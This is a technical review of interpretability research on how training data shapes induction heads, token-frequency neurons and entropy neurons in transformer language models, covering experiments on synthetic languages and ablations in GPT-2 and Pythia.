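In one experiment, Aoyama and colleagues selected 64-token passages of natural text so that a chosen share of them contained a repeated pair of tokens. A larger share produced stronger induction heads but did not make them appear earlier. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

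The point in training at which induction heads appeared depended on how many tokens the model processed at each weight update. A fitted formula puts it at about 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38 training tokens, where B is the number of sequences per update and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. This is about 46 million tokens with 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and about 820 million with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The number of parameters made no significant difference. An experimenter who trains on too few tokens could therefore wrongly conclude that induction heads don't form.

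### How reliable the repetition has to be

To control repetition more exactly, Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text from a table of how often each token follows another in English web pages. Each sequence had 64 tokens, with no repeats in the first half. In the second half, the generator could reuse an earlier token at each step, and could then follow it with the same token as before. They trained 60 models on different combinations of repetition frequency (how often tokens were reused) and reliability (how often a reused token was followed by the same token as before).

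Induction heads failed to form when either the repetition frequency or the reliability was too low. The fitted boundary is the curve reliability = 0.156 × f^−0.378, where f is the repetition frequency. On this curve, the best head's predicted prefix-matching score is one half. Some combinations slightly below the curve still produced induction heads. The table applies the formula to five frequencies. Its last column is frequency times reliability, which is the share of positions in the second half where a repeated pair occurs.

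| Repetition frequency | Reliability at the boundary | Share of positions with a repeated pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.9% |
| 0.03 | 0.59 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 3.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 7.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 15% |

When repetition is rare but reliable, a model needs about a sixteenth as many repeated pairs to learn to copy as when repetition is common but unreliable, so the number of pairs clearly does not decide the outcome. In the fitted model, the strength of the best head is more than twice as sensitive to log reliability as to log frequency.

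This is roughly what we would expect from the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the next token has an entropy of 6.2 bits without copying, and the token to be copied is otherwise very unlikely. If copying is right with probability r, an ideal predictor that uses the context reduces its loss by 6.2r − h(r) bits at each repeated token. The term h(r) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability r, and it is subtracted because the predictor doesn't know whether the pair will repeat. The reduction is 0.15 bits when r is 0.1, 0.98 bits when r is 0.3 and 5.1 bits when r is 0.9. Tripling the reliability from 0.1 to 0.3 therefore multiplies the reduction by more than six, while tripling the frequency only triples it. The estimate ignores other ways of predicting a repeated token, such as guessing any token from the first half, so it explains the direction of the result better than its size.

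The boundary does not transfer directly to natural text. In the web corpus that Aoyama and colleagues used for training, 64-token passages have an average repetition frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of 0.07. At that frequency, the formula requires a reliability of about 0.30 for induction heads to form, yet models trained on such passages do develop them. The natural-text figures cover whole passages, while the boundary describes only the second half of each sequence, but this difference is probably too small to explain the mismatch.

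Averages may be misleading because the generator applied the same reliability to every token, while in natural text the parts of a name such as "Noriega" repeat together almost every time and "the" is usually followed by something new. Multiplying the two averages suggests that about 1.2% of positions in the natural passages complete a repeated pair. According to the table, that would be enough to produce copying if most of these pairs came from a few very reliable tokens. Nobody appears to have tested this, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open how much tokens differ in how often they form repeated pairs.

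Average reliability also varies between corpora. With the same tokenizer and passage length, it was 0.16 in FineWeb, another collection of web pages, and 0.35 in The Pile, which mixes many kinds of text. A synthetic language that imitates natural repetition therefore has to imitate a particular corpus at a particular context length.

### Nine sources with different structure

The table of token pairs came from real English, so it had all the structure of English pairs. Aoyama and colleagues therefore also built the artificial languages used earlier to illustrate necessary, sufficient and modulating properties. Each language is a table of next-token probabilities, which they optimised to have three chosen properties.

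Each language has a Zipfian, Gaussian or uniform overall frequency distribution, and either has or lacks local dependency (the current token influences the next) and word categories. Tokens in the same category have similar rows in the table. Without local dependency, all rows are identical, so categories are impossible and only nine of the twelve combinations remain.

Local dependency was necessary only for a high prefix-matching score. When frequency and reliability were both 0.9, models trained without local dependency scored well on logit attribution and associative recall, so they did copy, even though no head attended strongly to the expected position. Aoyama and colleagues note that the training sequences were not fully independent draws, because the generator forced pairs to repeat. They do not know why the measures gave different results, and suggest that these models may copy by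 a different mechanism.

The result on the model's output may matter more for confidence components than the result on attention. A copy-suppression head acts when earlier layers predict a token that is in the context, and in principle the source of that prediction doesn't matter. A source without local dependency could therefore still lead to predictions for the head to suppress, as long as the experimenter adds frequent and reliable repetition.

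By every measurement, only the Zipfian language with categories produced induction heads near the boundary. When repetition was strong, induction heads also formed with equal frequencies, which fits Chan and colleagues' finding that copying does not require Zipfian frequencies.

The two experiments seem to disagree about the direction of the effect, since more skew weakened in-context learning of characters but helped induction heads form near the boundary. One difference is that Aoyama and colleagues held repetition fixed while they changed the frequencies. In an ordinary Zipfian source, most of the extra repetition comes from common tokens and gives the model little information. Something other than extra repetition must have helped near the boundary, perhaps the early practice on common tokens that Zucchet and colleagues' analysis suggests. The finding rests on a single combination of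 settings without repeated seeds, so it needs replication before anyone relies on it heavily.

### Is hierarchy the real cause?

A competing explanation is that models learn to copy because language is hierarchical. A document's topic affects its paragraphs, which affect their sentences. Researchers tested this idea by training a 17-million-parameter transformer on each of two artificial languages with 1,000 tokens. One was an n-gram source, in which each token depends only on a fixed number of preceding tokens. The other was a probabilistic grammar that builds documents from sections, paragraphs and sentences, and sentences from subjects, verbs and objects.

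The model trained on the grammar developed induction heads after about 6,000 training steps, while the model trained on the n-gram source never did. Only the model trained on the grammar showed the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate when researchers remove an earlier one. In GPT-2, copy suppression accounts for some compensation of this kind. In a smaller experiment with 64 tokens and ten pairs of random seeds, induction heads and compensation by individual heads were again much stronger with a hierarchical source than with a flat one. The researchers concluded that hierarchy is necessary for these mechanisms.

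Aoyama and colleagues' results are evidence against this conclusion, at least for induction heads. Their languages have no topics, paragraphs or nested phrases, and some have neither word categories nor unequal frequencies. Models trained on any of the languages with local dependency still formed induction heads when repetition was frequent and reliable.

Aoyama and colleagues also describe an experiment from *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman and colleagues, 2024) that used only two to eight symbols. The probabilities of one symbol following another kept changing, so a model had to estimate them from the context rather than store them in its weights. Induction heads still formed, so neither a large vocabulary nor nested structure is a general requirement for copying.

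A defender of the hierarchy explanation could argue that these sources also have a hidden layer. In Aoyama and colleagues' sequences, the pairs in the first half affect the second half, much as a topic affects a whole document. In Edelman and colleagues' experiment, the hidden layer is the current set of probabilities. This argument makes the two sets of results compatible, but it weakens the hierarchy claim, because the data then need only contain something that stays constant within a context and varies between contexts. Sentences and paragraphs are only one way to provide that.

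### What the n-gram source lacked

The published formula for the n-gram source suggests that it did not fail simply because it lacked reliable repetition. The probability of token t is proportional to 1/(t + 1)^α, where only the exponent α depends on the preceding tokens. The tokens therefore have the same ranking in every context, and token 0 is always the most likely.

The exponent is at least 2 in half of the contexts. At 2, token 0 has a probability of 61%, and two visits to the same context produce the same next token 40% of the time. At the minimum exponent of 1.2, these probabilities are 23% and 7%. Some of these repetitions are runs of a single token, which Aoyama and colleagues do not count, but the source evidently still contains many repeated pairs. Induction heads might well have formed if only the raw number of repeated pairs mattered.

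The repetition was uninformative because each token was a fresh draw from the same distribution. Once a model has learned the probabilities for a context, checking what followed that context earlier in the sequence does not improve its predictions. Aoyama and colleagues' generator makes pairs repeat more often than its probability table implies, so a model that checks earlier tokens can predict better than one that has memorised the table perfectly.

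Repetition in the grammar was informative because each document shuffled the frequency ranking of the words in each category, which has little to do with nesting. A verb that was common in one document could be rare in the next. With 300 verbs and a Zipf exponent of 1, each verb has an average probability of 0.33% at a position that requires a verb. After a verb has appeared once in a document, its probability at any later such position in that document rises to about 4.2%. The words are therefore bursty, and the context contains information about the document's ranking that the weights cannot store.

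The comparison therefore changed at least three properties together. The grammar had hierarchy and burstiness, and the n-gram source had neither. Their overall token frequencies also differed. The n-gram source strongly favoured the same few tokens throughout, while the grammar's shuffling made the words within each category about equally common over the whole corpus. Keeping the grammar but giving every document the same word ranking would show whether nested structure alone is enough. The Hydra result is confounded by the same differences. It may also result from the missing induction heads, because later layers have little to compensate for if earlier ones do nothing useful with the distant context.

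Chan and colleagues' results also fit this account. Using many characters and giving each one several labels made it harder for the model to answer from its weights, and bursty sequences made the context more useful. Across these experiments, models learned to copy when the context helped them predict something their weights could not easily supply. Burstiness, a large vocabulary and forced repetition can each create that situation, but none of them is necessary.

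### Measurements that miss confidence components

None of these experiments tested for confidence components, and most of their measurements would not have detected one. Zucchet and colleagues' regression task has no probabilities, so it does not involve confidence. Associative recall depends only on the ranking of the tokens, which an entropy neuron barely changes. A model could develop strong entropy neurons during Aoyama and colleagues' experiments without changing the results.

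Suppressing heads are even easier to misread. Aoyama and colleagues computed logit attribution from positive contributions only, so it does not show how far a head lowers the score of the copied token. The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends but not what it does with the information, so a high score can come from a head that copies or from one that suppresses, as in Şahin and colleagues' experiment. Telling them apart requires the sign of each head's effect on the token it attends to, which has not been measured for any of these synthetic languages.

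## What do token-frequency neurons do, and why would they need unequal token frequencies?

When the context is uninformative, a language model does best to give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in text, which is several percent for "the" and almost nothing for "hostages". This unigram distribution has the lowest average cross-entropy loss of all predictions that ignore the context. Token-frequency neurons move the model's prediction towards or away from it.

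Stolfo and colleagues discovered token-frequency neurons in models trained on text. The argument that these neurons need unequal token frequencies rests on derivations, because it has not been tested directly on a synthetic language. Measurements of real models support parts of these derivations and complicate others.

### How to find a token-frequency neuron

Stolfo and colleagues began with Pythia 410M, whose training corpus, The Pile, is public. They counted how often each token occurs in the corpus and compared these frequencies, called the unigram distribution, with the model's predictions at 10,000 positions. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which here is the extra loss from using the model's prediction to guess tokens drawn from the unigram distribution. By this measure, the model's predictions tended to be closer to the unigram distribution where it was less confident.

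A neuron could contribute to this by changing each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. To test for such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues built a vector v with one entry per token. If token i has frequency f_i, its entry is ln f_i minus the average of ln f over the vocabulary. In a vocabulary of three tokens with frequencies of 80%, 16% and 4%, the entries would be 1.54, −0.07 and −1.46. Subtracting the average doesn't affect predictions, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged.

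Adding s times this vector to the logits multiplies each token's probability by f_i^s, and softmax then rescales the results to add up to 1. If all the logits are equal at first, s = 1 gives exactly the unigram distribution. A negative s makes rare tokens more likely relative to common ones.

The ablation has two versions. In the first, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and recorded how much the loss changed at each position, ignoring the sign. The average change is the neuron's total effect. In the second, they made the same replacement but then adjusted the logits to cancel any change along v. If l stands for the original logits and l′ for the logits after the replacement, the adjusted logits are

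l′ + ((l·v − l′·v) / ‖v‖²) v

The dot products measure how far each set of logits points along v, so the added term restores the original component along v. The remaining change in loss is the direct effect, which does not depend on the frequency direction. The share of the total effect that depends on the frequency direction is one minus the ratio of the direct effect to the total effect.

In Pythia 410M, a substantial share of the effect of several final-layer neurons came through the frequency direction. Ablating these neurons changed the divergence from the unigram distribution about as much as ablating some entropy neurons did. GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B also have such neurons, for which the share is around 0.6. Their effect on the divergence was again similar to that of the entropy neurons in Pythia 1B, but much smaller in GPT-2 Small. Stolfo and colleagues had no access to GPT-2's training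 corpus, so they estimated its token frequencies from 500 million tokens of OpenWebText.

The share can also be negative. Some neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B had a larger effect when the researchers cancelled the change along the frequency direction v, so that change had been offsetting the neurons' other effects.

### A neuron that retreats by suppressing common tokens

Stolfo and colleagues looked most closely at neuron 417 in the final layer of Pythia 410M. When its activation rises, the prediction moves towards the unigram distribution and becomes less confident. Its output weights point against v, so it lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, the opposite of what one would expect.

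Their explanation is that the model, on average, gives common tokens more probability than their frequencies justify, so moving back towards the unigram distribution means suppressing them. Differentiating the KL divergence shows that a small push against common tokens reduces it exactly when the average log frequency of tokens is higher under the model's prediction than under the unigram distribution. For example, if there are only two tokens, with frequencies of 80% and 20%, and the model gives the common one 90%, pushing it down brings the prediction closer to the unigram distribution. If the model gives it 60%, the same push takes the prediction further away.

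This condition can hold in particular contexts without holding for the model as a whole. If a model's probabilities are accurate, their average over all contexts equals the unigram distribution, but the model must still give a common token a high probability after a phrase like "at the end". The comparison that Stolfo and colleagues plotted for neuron 417 covers only positions where the model ranked the right token first, and common words are probably overrepresented there. The bias towards common tokens in that comparison may come from the selection of positions rather than from a general bias in the model.

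Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) report something similar in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*. They counted how often Pythia-12B, a larger model from the same family, chose each token as its top prediction. On logarithmic scales, this count rose with token frequency at a slope of 1.35, where 1 would mean that the count was proportional to frequency. However, counting only top predictions exaggerates any preference between tokens, because a perfect model that always had to give "the" a probability of 60% and "a" 40% would choose "the" every time.

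On repeated text, neuron 417 has the opposite effect and makes the model more confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave Pythia 410M passages of 100 tokens twice in a row. The neuron became more active during the second copy, and when they capped its activation there, the predictions became more spread out.

A likely reason is that the effect of suppressing common tokens depends on which token the model considers most likely. Suppose token A is 100 times as common as token B, and the neuron adds −0.1 times v to the logits. This multiplies the odds of A against B by 100^−0.1, or 0.63. If the model gave A 80%, that falls to 72% and the model becomes less confident, whereas 80% for B would rise to 86% and make it more confident. In repeated text, the most likely token is the one that came next the first time. It is often a fairly rare word, while many of the alternatives are probably common.

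### Equal frequencies leave only flattening

In a synthetic language that uses all its tokens equally often, ln f is the same for every token, and subtracting the average leaves a vector of zeros. The language therefore has no frequency direction, and the formula for the adjusted logits divides by zero, so a token-frequency neuron is undefined.

Retreating to the unigram distribution also becomes a simpler operation. One way to retreat is to blend the logarithms of two distributions, with weight w on the unigram distribution and 1 − w on the current prediction. Apart from a constant that softmax ignores, the new logits are

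(1 − w) l + w v

The first term shrinks all the logits by the same factor, which flattens the distribution as entropy neurons do. The second term adds the token frequencies. When all frequencies are equal, the second term is zero, so moving toward the unigram distribution is the same as flattening. A model trained on such a language might still use entropy neurons, but it would have no use for token-frequency neurons.

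When token frequencies are unequal, flattening alone gives the wrong fallback, because it ends with every token equally likely. For a GPT-2-scale model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a uniform guess has a loss of 10.8 nats per token on web text (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). The unigram distribution, which gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, has a loss of 7.66 nats. This gap of about 3.2 nats means the unigram distribution typically gives the actual next token about 24 times as much probability as the uniform guess does.

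Sampling noise can hide the difference between a zero vector and a small one. Suppose an experimenter draws a million tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 10,000 and estimates the frequencies by counting. Each token occurs about 100 times, give or take 10, so the entries of v are typically around 0.1 in size instead of zero. The ablation would still run, because it uses only the vector's direction, but its choice of neurons would reflect noise. Using the frequencies the experimenter set instead of the counted ones avoids the problem.

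### Why unequal frequencies are not enough

If every token is drawn independently from a Zipfian distribution, the unigram distribution is the right prediction at every position. A model can produce it by adding a fixed offset to each token's logit. A neuron could supply these offsets, but its activation would be the same at every position, so an ablation that replaces the activation with its average would have no effect. The ablation can detect the neuron only if its activation varies with context, and that variation is useful only if predictions should be closer to the unigram distribution in some contexts than in others.

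Scarce evidence creates such a need. Suppose a learner has seen a context n times and counted how often each token came next. A standard way to combine these counts with the overall frequencies is

p = (count + c × unigram) / (n + c)

Here c is the number of observations that the unigram distribution counts as. This estimate is the best possible if the true probabilities vary across contexts according to a Dirichlet prior centered on the unigram distribution. The weight on the unigram distribution is c/(n + c), so it falls as observations accumulate.

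The table uses c = 8 and compares an unfamiliar context with a familiar one. The rare token makes up 0.1% of the data but has followed the context half the time, while the common token makes up 5% but has never followed it.

| | Context seen 2 times | Context seen 72 times |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the unigram distribution | 80% | 10% |
| Probability of the rare token | 10% | 45% |
| Probability of the common token | 4% | 0.5% |
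| Probability of the common token if the fallback is uniform over 50,000 tokens | 0.0016% | 0.0002% |

No fixed weight suits both contexts. With a weight of 80% in the familiar context, the rare token would get 10% instead of 45%, raising the loss from 0.8 to 2.3 when that token came next. With a weight of 10% in the unfamiliar context, the common token would get 0.5% instead of 4%, raising its loss from 3.2 to 5.3. A uniform fallback would be much worse, giving the common token a loss of 11.0 in the unfamiliar context.

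Older language models, which counted short sequences of words, used formulas of this kind. In *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022) compare the use of unigram probabilities in neural networks to these older models' "back-off" methods. The formula shows what a good predictor should do, but not how a transformer does it, because a transformer does not keep explicit counts.

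Even with unlimited data, the best prediction can also be closer to the unigram distribution in some contexts than in others. For example, a synthetic language could include a special token after which the next token is a fresh draw from the unigram distribution, while every other token strongly predicts its successor.

Contexts can differ widely in entropy without making a token-frequency neuron useful to the model. After "She opened the", for example, many nouns are possible, but "of" is very unlikely even though it is one of the most common words in English. A model that has learned this context well should spread its probability over suitable nouns rather than shift toward the overall token frequencies.

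### Fixed offsets can do part of the job

Even if a model has to move toward the unigram distribution by different amounts in different contexts, it may not need token-frequency neurons. Its logits could be the sum of a fixed part, equal to ln f, where f is each token's frequency, and a part that depends on the context. When the context is uninformative, shrinking the second part to zero leaves exactly the unigram distribution, with no change to the fixed part.

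GPT-2 has a place to keep such a fixed part. After its final LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, it adds a learned vector b. The logits are therefore

W(γ ⊙ (x − m)/σ) + Wb

where x is the residual stream, m and σ are its mean and standard deviation, γ is a learned scaling of each entry, and W is the unembedding. The term Wb gives every token an offset that is the same in all contexts. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) makes the same split and notes that tokens with more negative offsets tend to get lower probabilities.

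*Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi et al., 2023) measured what these offsets do. In GPT-2 Small, their rank correlation with word frequency was 0.78. The researchers then removed b and compared the model's predictions, averaged over many positions, with the word frequencies in the corpus. Without b, the model gave common words less probability and rare words more. The table gives the KL divergence between the average prediction and the corpus frequencies.

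| Model | With b | Without b |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Entropy neurons increase σ, which shrinks the first term of the formula but leaves Wb unchanged. In GPT-2 Small, they should therefore move predictions towards the distribution that the offsets encode, which roughly follows word frequency, rather than towards a uniform distribution. This could explain why entropy neurons in that model affect the divergence from the unigram distribution so much more than token-frequency neurons do. Nobody appears to have tested this by removing b and repeating Stolfo and colleagues' ablations.

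Larger models seem to store frequency information mainly elsewhere. In five of the eight models they studied, Macocco and colleagues found that a few entries of the final vector have extreme values for most inputs and together constantly push the prediction towards common tokens. Pythia-12B has 36 of these outlier dimensions out of 5,120. Setting them to zero lowered the model's accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When the researchers kept only the outlier dimensions, the model predicted just 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" for nearly a third of the inputs.

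When a rarer token is the right prediction, the other dimensions outweigh this constant push toward common tokens. The outlier dimensions hold fixed information about token frequency, and other parts of the model adjust the prediction. A neuron like 417, which suppresses common tokens, would fit this arrangement, but it belongs to a smaller model and no one seems to have connected the two findings. The remaining three models, OPT-13B, Gemma-9B and Stable-12B, behaved differently in various ways, so the arrangement is not universal.

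In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) looked for frequency information in the unembedding matrices of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral. A standard decomposition splits such a matrix into directions, ordered by how strongly each can affect the logits. They calculated the vector whose logits best match the log frequencies of tokens, then removed one direction at a time. The logits of the 100 most common tokens changed most when they removed the strongest and the weakest directions.

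This result is harder to interpret than Stolfo and colleagues' measurements because Wu and colleagues did not centre the log frequencies, so part of the change could be a constant added to every logit, which softmax ignores. They also divided the change by the size of the original logits. Since common tokens have log frequencies closest to zero, the same constant would look largest for those tokens.

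### How a frequency direction forms during training

Models learn token frequencies before they learn much else. Meister and colleagues trained translation models and found that after a few hundred updates, the models' predictions closely matched the unigram distribution regardless of context. A language with equal token frequencies would have no such stage, because an untrained model already predicts something close to a uniform distribution.

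One researcher followed this process in a toy model and then in a GPT-2-scale model. The toy model had to predict each digit from the previous one, though the digits were drawn independently, with 9 ten times as likely as 0. The smallest version had no attention heads or neurons. It had one number for each input digit and one for each output digit, and it multiplied the two to get each logit. Training made the input numbers equal, and the output numbers came to match the digits' frequencies.

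When each digit had two numbers instead of one, training spread the frequencies over both dimensions. But when the researcher started the first input number at 10 for every digit, the frequencies were stored entirely in that dimension and the output numbers in the second stayed at zero, because a large activation that is always present makes the output weights attached to it learn faster. When the researcher then added an exception, so that 9 always followed 3, the first dimension still handled most of the pattern common to all inputs, and the second contributed more to the exception.

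The larger model had 768 dimensions and no biases, and trained on web text for 600 steps. By chance, the starting vector for "the" had an extreme value of −3.72 in dimension 275. Since "the" made up 3.36% of the text, this pulled the average activation in that dimension down to −0.22. The first update lowered the output weights in dimension 275 for tokens that often follow "the", which tend to be common. At the next step, neurons throughout the model learned to push activations towards the output weights of common tokens. This moved 98% of activations further down, and the process then reinforced itself.

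After 600 steps, dimension 275 alone could produce roughly the unigram distribution. Two other dimensions carried variants of it, one for the start of a document and one for the middle of a word. The best combination reached a loss of 7.73 against the overall token frequencies, close to the minimum of 7.66. The researcher called this combination an "uncertainty vector" because neurons can add it in ambiguous contexts and subtract it when they detect a specific fact.

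Unequal frequencies helped start this process and made its result useful. The value of −3.72 for "the" accounts for about −0.125 of the average activation of −0.22. If all 50,257 tokens had been equally common, the same value would have shifted the average by only 0.00007. However, this evidence comes from a single training run, and the researcher did not ablate the neurons or train a model on data with equal frequencies.

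The researcher also argued that the model forms this direction partly because it has no output bias, which is a freely adjustable offset for each token. An output bias could model the unigram distribution directly, leaving less pressure for other parts of the model to do so. The researcher did not train a model with an output bias to test this, and other evidence suggests that training may not use one in this way. When Meister and colleagues started the output biases of their translation models at zero, the biases barely changed during training. Kobayashi and colleagues found that removing the output bias from BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, had little effect on how well its predictions matched word frequencies. In the base version, the divergence rose from 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.39 when they removed b.

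The toy model suggests why. An output bias behaves like an output weight whose activation is always 1. Under plain gradient descent, an output weight with a constant activation of h changes its token's logit h² times as fast as a bias does. If h is 10, the weight fits the frequencies 100 times as fast, and little error remains for the bias to correct. Optimisers that rescale each weight's updates, such as the one Meister and colleagues used, reduce the weight's advantage but do not remove it.

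The starting weights can also affect where a model stores frequency information. Meister and colleagues trained some models with the output bias initially set to ln f. The bias stayed close to that value, and the models performed as well or better on five of the six datasets. In an ordinary model, the average log probability of the correct token was higher for common tokens than for rare ones, even when the output bias was left out. In the models that started with ln f, leaving out the bias reversed this trend, so the rest of the network had apparently specialised in things other than token frequency.

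The data were the same in both cases, so a synthetic language with suitable token frequencies might produce token-frequency neurons in one model but not in another that differs only in its biases or starting weights. However, Meister and colleagues did not look for such neurons, and translation models may differ from ordinary language models in this respect.

### Neurons for rare tokens

In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) found neurons that matter especially for rare tokens. They ablated final-layer neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia models and ranked them by how much the loss on rare tokens changed. For most of the influential neurons, influence was proportional to a power of rank. But the top 1.7% in Pythia 410M had more influence than this relationship predicted, and this group emerged gradually during training. Some of the neurons boosted rare tokens and others suppressed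 them.

The same three researchers repeated the ranking for common tokens in *Distributed Specialization* (2025) and found the smooth curve without the extra group at the top. In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu (2025) again found the group only for rare tokens, though with just 15 to 20 neurons, and described the findings as correlational. The first paper defined rare tokens as correctly spelled English words from the less frequent half of the distribution, while the second used the bottom 15% after removing the rarest tokens.

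Some of these may be token-frequency neurons, because a push along v has a large effect on rare tokens. Suppose a model predicts the unigram distribution of a Zipfian language with 10,000 tokens and an exponent of 1. If a neuron adds a small multiple s of v to the logits, the loss on the 5,000th most common token rises by about 4.2s, while the average absolute change over all the text is only 2.4s. Ranking neurons by their effect on rare tokens therefore favours token-frequency neurons, but it would also pick out a neuron that boosts one group of rare words. Liu and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on the loss and did not measure how much of that effect came from changes along the frequency direction, so it is unknown how many of them are token-frequency neurons.

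### What a large vocabulary adds

A large vocabulary cannot replace unequal frequencies, because equally common tokens have no frequency direction no matter how many there are. But it can make unequal frequencies matter more. The table gives the loss of two fallbacks in languages whose tokens follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1.

| Vocabulary | Uniform guess | Unigram distribution | Gap in nats |
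|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| 50,257 | 10.8 | 7.6 | 3.3 |

The last row is close to the values of 10.8 and 7.66 for real web text. With only ten tokens, a model that flattens its predictions does only slightly worse than one that falls back on the unigram distribution, so training is less likely to produce a separate mechanism for token frequency.

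The gap depends on both the exponent and the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and an exponent of 1.3, it is about 3.2 nats, the same as for the web text, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. An experimenter can therefore use a much smaller vocabulary and still match the web text's penalty for falling back to a uniform distribution. The vocabulary cannot be arbitrarily small, because the gap cannot exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

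Size also makes evidence scarcer, because a long tail of rare tokens produces many contexts like the one seen twice in the back-off example. Rare tokens are also hard to learn in other ways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier findings that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, harms rare tokens most, and that induction heads copy them less well. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) plots the length of each token's output vector in OLMo-1B after 20 billion tokens of training. The vectors get longer as frequency rises to about 10,000 occurrences, then shorter for the most common tokens.

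A shortage of dimensions may be a third contributor. GPT-2 Small has 50,257 tokens but only 768 dimensions, so it cannot give each token its own direction, and one shared direction that shifts thousands of logits at once is a compact way to store frequencies. But the toy model with ten digits also learned a shared frequency direction, even with only one or two dimensions, so the direction does not require a large vocabulary. That model had no neurons and its digits were almost all independent, so we cannot tell from it whether such a small language could produce neurons that push along the direction by different amounts in different contexts.

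## What do entropy neurons do, and how far do they depend on the data?

An entropy neuron scales all the logits by nearly the same factor, so it changes the model's confidence without favouring particular tokens. It does this indirectly, by changing the number that LayerNorm divides by. A token-frequency neuron, by contrast, changes each logit by an amount that depends on how common the token is.

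### How one neuron shrinks every logit

A neuron in the final layer adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. For most neurons, the unembedding turns that vector into higher logits for some tokens and lower logits for others. An entropy neuron's vector usually has a large norm and lies in directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero, so it barely changes any logit directly but increases the norm of the residual stream. LayerNorm subtracts the stream's mean and divides by a number proportional to the norm of the result, so the rest of the stream shrinks, and the logits shrink with it.

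Suppose the residual stream has a length of 10 after LayerNorm subtracts the mean, and three tokens have logits of 3, 1 and 0. A neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to the stream, in a direction that doesn't affect the logits. The new length is √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20, so LayerNorm divides by twice as much and the logits halve to 1.5, 0.5 and 0.

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy |
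|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits 3, 1, 0 | 84% | 11% | 4% | 0.76 bits |
| Logits 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 63% | 23% | 14% | 1.31 bits |

The ranking stays the same. In GPT-2 it can change slightly, because LayerNorm adds its fixed offsets after dividing, and these don't shrink.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) introduced the name "entropy neuron" in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They were looking for neurons with large weights, because a neuron that keeps them despite weight decay is probably useful. In a model the size of GPT-2 Medium, the neuron with the 15th largest weights had the most uniform effect on the logits, so it seemed to do almost nothing. When they raised its activation, LayerNorm's divisor rose sharply and the predictions became more spread out. They compared this to raising the temperature, the number that all the logits are divided by when a model generates text.

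They also found a neuron one layer earlier whose output vector pointed in nearly the opposite direction. Raising its activation made the model more confident. This can happen if the stream already has a component in the ignored direction, because the opposite vector cancels it and shortens the stream. The same kind of cancellation might explain why raising the first neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy.

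### How to recognise an entropy neuron

Stolfo and colleagues used three measurements. For the first, logit variance, they calculated the cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and each token's row of the unembedding, then took the variance over the vocabulary. A low variance means that the neuron changes all the logits by similar amounts, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged.

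The second measurement is the share of a neuron's output vector that lies in the unembedding's null space, the set of directions that have no effect on the logits. The unembedding's singular values measure how strongly each of its perpendicular directions affects the logits. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 directions, these values drop to nearly zero at around the 755th. Stolfo and colleagues treated the last 12 directions as an effective null space and divided the length of the vector's component in that space by the vector's total length. A random vector would score about √(12/768), or 0.13. The output vectors of the six entropy neurons they selected lay almost entirely in the null space.

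The third measurement tests whether the neuron's effect passes through LayerNorm. It uses the same pair of ablations as for token-frequency neurons, except that the second holds LayerNorm's divisor at its original value instead of cancelling the change along the frequency direction. Comparing the two ablations gives the share of the effect that depends on the divisor. Fixing the divisor removed much of the entropy neurons' effect but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

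This share was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but about 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. All of these models trained on large collections of text, so broad properties such as unequal token frequencies probably don't explain the gap. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training settings caused it. But the training corpora also differed, and nobody appears to have separated these possible causes.

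The mechanism also works with RMSNorm, which LLaMA2 uses. Unlike LayerNorm, RMSNorm divides by the residual stream's size without first subtracting the mean.

### Entropy neurons in repeated text

Copying can make a model very confident, so repeated text is a natural place to look for mechanisms that lower confidence. Stolfo and colleagues gave both Pythia 410M and GPT-2 Small 100-token passages that each appeared twice in a row. GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy fell during the second copy, and the average activations of four of its six entropy neurons changed substantially.

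One of them, neuron 11.2378 (number 2378 in layer 11, the final layer), had by far the largest effect. When the researchers capped its activation at its average from the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron therefore made the model much less certain that the repetition would continue. Capping two of the other neurons slightly raised the entropy, so those neurons made the model more confident.

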